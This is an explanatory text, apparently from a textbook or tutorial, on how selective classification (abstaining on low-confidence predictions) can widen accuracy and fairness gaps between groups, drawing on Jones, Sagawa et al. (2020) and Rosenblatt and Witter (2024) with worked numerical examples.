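A group can get worse results even if its mix of classes matches everyone else's. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets in which networks learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom doctors have not yet diagnosed.

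On all five datasets, refusing the least confident predictions raised average accuracy. The worst-off group fared differently:

- On CelebA, where the network judges hair colour in photographs of faces, the group's accuracy fell as refusals rose.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage dropped to half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

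Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the softmax score.

Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is positive when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong. For two classes its size is ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives its predicted label, and it is zero when the network is undecided. With a threshold t, the classifier abstains on every input whose signed confidence is between −t and t. Its accuracy on the remaining inputs from a group depends on how much of the group lies above t and how much lies below −t.

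They prove a rule for symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, a condition that bell curves satisfy. If a group's accuracy without refusals is at least 50%, a higher threshold raises its accuracy on the inputs the classifier answers. Below 50%, it lowers that accuracy because most of the confident labels are wrong.

Suppose three groups have bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages. The first group makes up 80% of the population and the others 10% each. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a softmax score of about 0.88:

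| Group | Average signed confidence | Accuracy, no refusals | Accuracy, threshold 1 | Coverage, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Second group | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Third group | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | | 77% | 89% | 48% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, while accuracy on the third group falls. The second group improves, but it falls further behind the majority and gets fewer labels.

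Jones and colleagues also ask when refusing would help the worst group at least as much as a neutral rule would. Their neutral rule makes the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions but spreads them at random, without regard to group. For groups with accuracies above 50%, a necessary condition is

(others' density at zero confidence) / (worst group's density at zero) ≤ (others' error rate) / (worst group's error rate)

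As the threshold rises, the classifier rejects the inputs near zero first, so the worst group needs enough of its predictions there. If its error rate is four times that of the others, its density at zero must be at least four times theirs. For the second group and the majority in the table, confident errors make this condition fail, with 0.63 on the left side and 0.40 on the right.

### Training for the worst group, or separate thresholds

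Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimization as a remedy, which trains a network to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. This made accuracy without refusals more equal across groups, and refusing then raised accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. Small gaps between groups remained on the X-rays and on a set of bird photographs. The method requires a group label for each training example, but not for new inputs.

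They did not test a separate refusal threshold for each group. Such thresholds require knowing the group of every new input, and they work only if confidence ranks predictions well within each group. In the bell-curve example, raising the second group's accuracy from 68% to 80% requires a threshold of about 2.5, at which the network labels only 1.5% of the group. For the third group, every stricter threshold lowers accuracy further. Only a better classifier would fix this, and until one exists, a person should decide the third group's cases.

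Equal accuracy is also a different goal from equal outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, measured statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often they receive the favourable prediction. They used XGBoost instead of neural networks, on five datasets about matters such as income and credit. Refusing uncertain cases lowered the error rate, but its effect on parity was as erratic as that of refusing at random. These are three of their results for predicting income:

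| Method | Coverage | Error rate | Difference in favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100% | 22% | 18 points |
| Refusing uncertain cases | 83% | 18% | 19 points |
| Adjusting decision thresholds by group | 100% | 23% | 3 points |

Refusals did not remove the difference. Adjusting the decision thresholds nearly did, but it added one point of error and widened the gap in how often a favourable prediction was right from about 6 points to 24. An organisation has to decide which kind of equality it needs before it chooses a remedy.

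Evaluators can report the correct, misclassified and unassured counts for every class and group that matters, whatever remedy they use. This requires little beyond the group labels, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. Rule B labelled 8 of the 50 patients with the rare disease and got 2 wrong, an observed selective risk of 25%. Because it labelled so few, the upper 95% bound on that risk is about 60%. Tightening the bound requires the rule to label more patients from that class, which takes longer when it abstains on most of them.
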